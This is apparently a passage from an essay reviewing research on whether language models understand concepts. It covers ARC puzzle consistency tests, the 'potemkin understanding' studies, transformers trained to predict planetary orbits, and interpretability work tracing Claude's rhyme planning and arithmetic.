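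If the model either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it without error, or didn't know it at all, those two figures would be equal. If it had a 63% chance of solving any grid, whatever the puzzle, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual result falls between these cases. Some of the gap must come from slips, since a single wrong cell fails a grid, and a model that knew the rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. But slips alone can't easily explain a gap of 70 points, which suggests that the model often uses part of a rule, or a shortcut that works on some grids and not others.

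Scores were lowest for counting, comparing objects and putting them in order. Qwen scored between 33% and 40% on these, against 83% for finding a centre. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that the three examples were enough to determine each rule, but they did not test people on the new puzzles. They also used only models whose weights are public, none of which is as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. So the inconsistency persists in newer models of moderate strength. It is less clear whether the shortcuts that Beger and colleagues found also persist, because Mondorf and colleagues scored grids and did not collect rules.

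### Explaining an idea and using it

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. It can still test people's understanding because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question is enough to reveal it.

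Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this exact. An interpretation f of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f ∈ F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way will get at least one question in S wrong. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F, the set of human interpretations, so the model can answer every question in S correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about Catherine the Great's minister.

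"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. They misjudged whether an example was genuine about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

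The models also had to judge examples they had produced. On average they contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rarely contradicted itself but was as bad as most of the others at using the concepts.

The experiment's weak point is its assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. People sometimes recite definitions they can't apply, which is why Turing's examiners questioned students who might have learnt something parrot fashion. Some of the tasks were also hard. For psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists' judgements served as the correct answers. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept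 would make, and the rhyming failure is a convincing one. But they did not give the tasks to a group of people, so the human failure rate is unknown.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to complete five further tasks, each in a separate session: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly made puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

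Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), however well it understands the puzzles. A fairer check used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given all five tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. Using different tests therefore catches somewhat more failures than repeating one, but most of the failures would have appeared with repetition alone.

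When a model had written a correct program for a rule and then gave a wrong answer in one of the other tests, the answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. This figure is less informative than it seems, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, yet the paper treats it as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Some answers did agree, presumably because a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples, and some of these programs would have failed on others.

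The main question is how often a model with the right program still makes mistakes, and whether people would make fewer. The separate sessions make this hard to judge, because the model had to work out the rule afresh for each question and may have arrived at a different one, whereas a person would remember it. When GPT-5.4 took the whole set twice, it passed everything on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were the same. For the new puzzles, the team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each in the ordinary way. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

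The models' mistakes may not always be as alien as the word "potemkin" implies. On the new puzzles, the wrong examples that the models most often accepted as correct were ones people had made, some by honest error. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these and the other models accepted more, but GPT-5.4 accepted hardly any of the examples that a program had spoiled.

Models from early 2026 still show a gap between explaining a concept and using it, on puzzles though not necessarily on haiku. Researchers don't yet know how this gap compares in size with the same gap in people.

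### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton could explain why, using a law of gravitation that also applied to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

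They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it a little further on a new task, which was to give the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law the force is

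F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. If the network had been predicting orbits by way of this law, it should have picked up the new task from a few examples.

The network did badly. Vafa and colleagues then took its answers for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each set. The program found a different formula each time, and none was close to Newton's. One depended on the sine of the distance, and another didn't include distance. A simpler method that was given the true masses and distances recovered the correct law in every sample.

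The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. A pebble and a planet that start from the same place at the same speed follow nearly the same orbit. The network therefore had little chance of working out the force from the orbit alone, and the experimenters allowed for this in two tests. In one, they rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the other, they supplied two true force values from every system the network had to deal with. Anyone who knows Newton's law can work out the rest from one such value by comparing distances.

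The same researchers found a clue to what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on records of the board game Othello and had them reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour, but they frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the real boards. Training had rewarded the networks for predicting moves, and they had learnt only as much about the board as they needed to do that.

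Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how the network was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. The network began training with no information that intervals 3,500 and 3,501 were adjacent, and it never learnt this properly. Without an accurate representation of space, it could not calculate distances, let alone forces.

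So Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They then looked for physical quantities inside it with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's internal activity, with the weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. When the network was given the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, so the network had learned to model the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did.

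When it could see only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the force became almost perfectly readable. The reason lies in the formula for the next position after a short time Δ:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + a × Δ²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends the path towards the sun. The acceleration, a, is the force on the planet divided by its mass. A network given too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse almost has to compute a.

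This answers part of the original finding. A transformer can represent a Newtonian force, and whether it does depends on its design. But the Newtonian network predicted less accurately over long stretches than the Keplerian one, so selecting networks by their predictions would have meant rejecting the one that represented the force. Liu and colleagues also worked on an easier problem, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Finally, a probe shows only that a quantity is present in the network, not that the network could put it to a new use, and the network of Vafa and colleagues failed at new uses.

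Both studies used small networks trained only on orbits, while a language model's training data includes Newton's law many times. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra understands gravity. They do show that even nearly perfect prediction is not enough to infer that a model has grasped the underlying law.

### Tracing a computation

To get past the weakness of probes, researchers can change something inside a network and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Anthropic did this with its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that become active for something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or a number ending in 6. They traced which features affected which others, then checked the result by suppressing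 or adding features in the model itself.

In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". Claude produces text one token at a time, but here it had picked the last word in advance and wrote the rest of the line to fit it.

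In another experiment, Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum to be in the low nineties. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and Claude had presumably learnt the explanation from them, separately from the method it used.

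This is a problem for every study that relies on what models report about themselves, including the ones about news sites and coloured grids. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rules their models stated matched the grids the models produced, and more than 90% did. But Claude's false account of its addition would have passed the same check, because carrying the 1 also gives 95.

Claude's mistaken account does not obviously count against its understanding of addition, because people also give poor accounts of their own reasoning. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Dismissing Claude's method because no school teaches it would be Millière and Rathkopf's second form of bias. The method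 is more than a list of memorised sums, because the features for last digits were also active in quite different settings, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. Claude did, however, lack the connection between doing a sum and explaining it that a pupil who understands carrying has.

The tracing has its own limits. The researchers said they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The model is also several generations old. More recently, Mondorf and colleagues looked inside Qwen3.5-27B as it read their puzzles. They took pairs of puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, and measured how often the model's internal states for the pair were closer together than those for puzzles with different operations. The rate expected by chance was 50%. In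 the middle layers it was 73%, and still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to have something like a general notion of moving an object, but it did not solve the puzzles reliably, getting all ten grids right on only 23% of them.

### Degrees of understanding

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use such findings to argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that understanding comes in degrees. They distinguish three levels, each bringing more together than the one before.

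At the lowest level of understanding, a model has a concept if a single feature responds to the many forms in which a thing appears, such as a bridge's name in several languages and a photograph of it. At the next level, the model connects these features into facts and keeps track of changes. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

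At the highest level, a compact procedure replaces many separate facts. The clearest example is a small network that learned to add on a clock face, where 8 + 7 is 3. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After much more training, it came to represent each number as an angle and add by combining the angles, and then it got the other sums right too.

Beckmann and Queloz add that networks often run several mechanisms side by side, some general and some crude. This fits the experiments better than a simple yes or no answer about whether a model understands. A model can have a real notion of moving an object, a shortcut for finding the middle of a row, and a borrowed explanation of how it adds. But their account treats understanding as internal organisation, which Searle would reject. Its best example of the highest level also comes from a network that can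 only add, and nobody has shown how much of a leading model's performance depends on such procedures.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest pushing a model's internal state for one puzzle towards the cluster for another operation, say from recolouring to moving, to see whether the model then moves the objects. If it did, the cluster would be part of how the model solves puzzles. If it kept recolouring them, the cluster might be a by-product that the model never uses.
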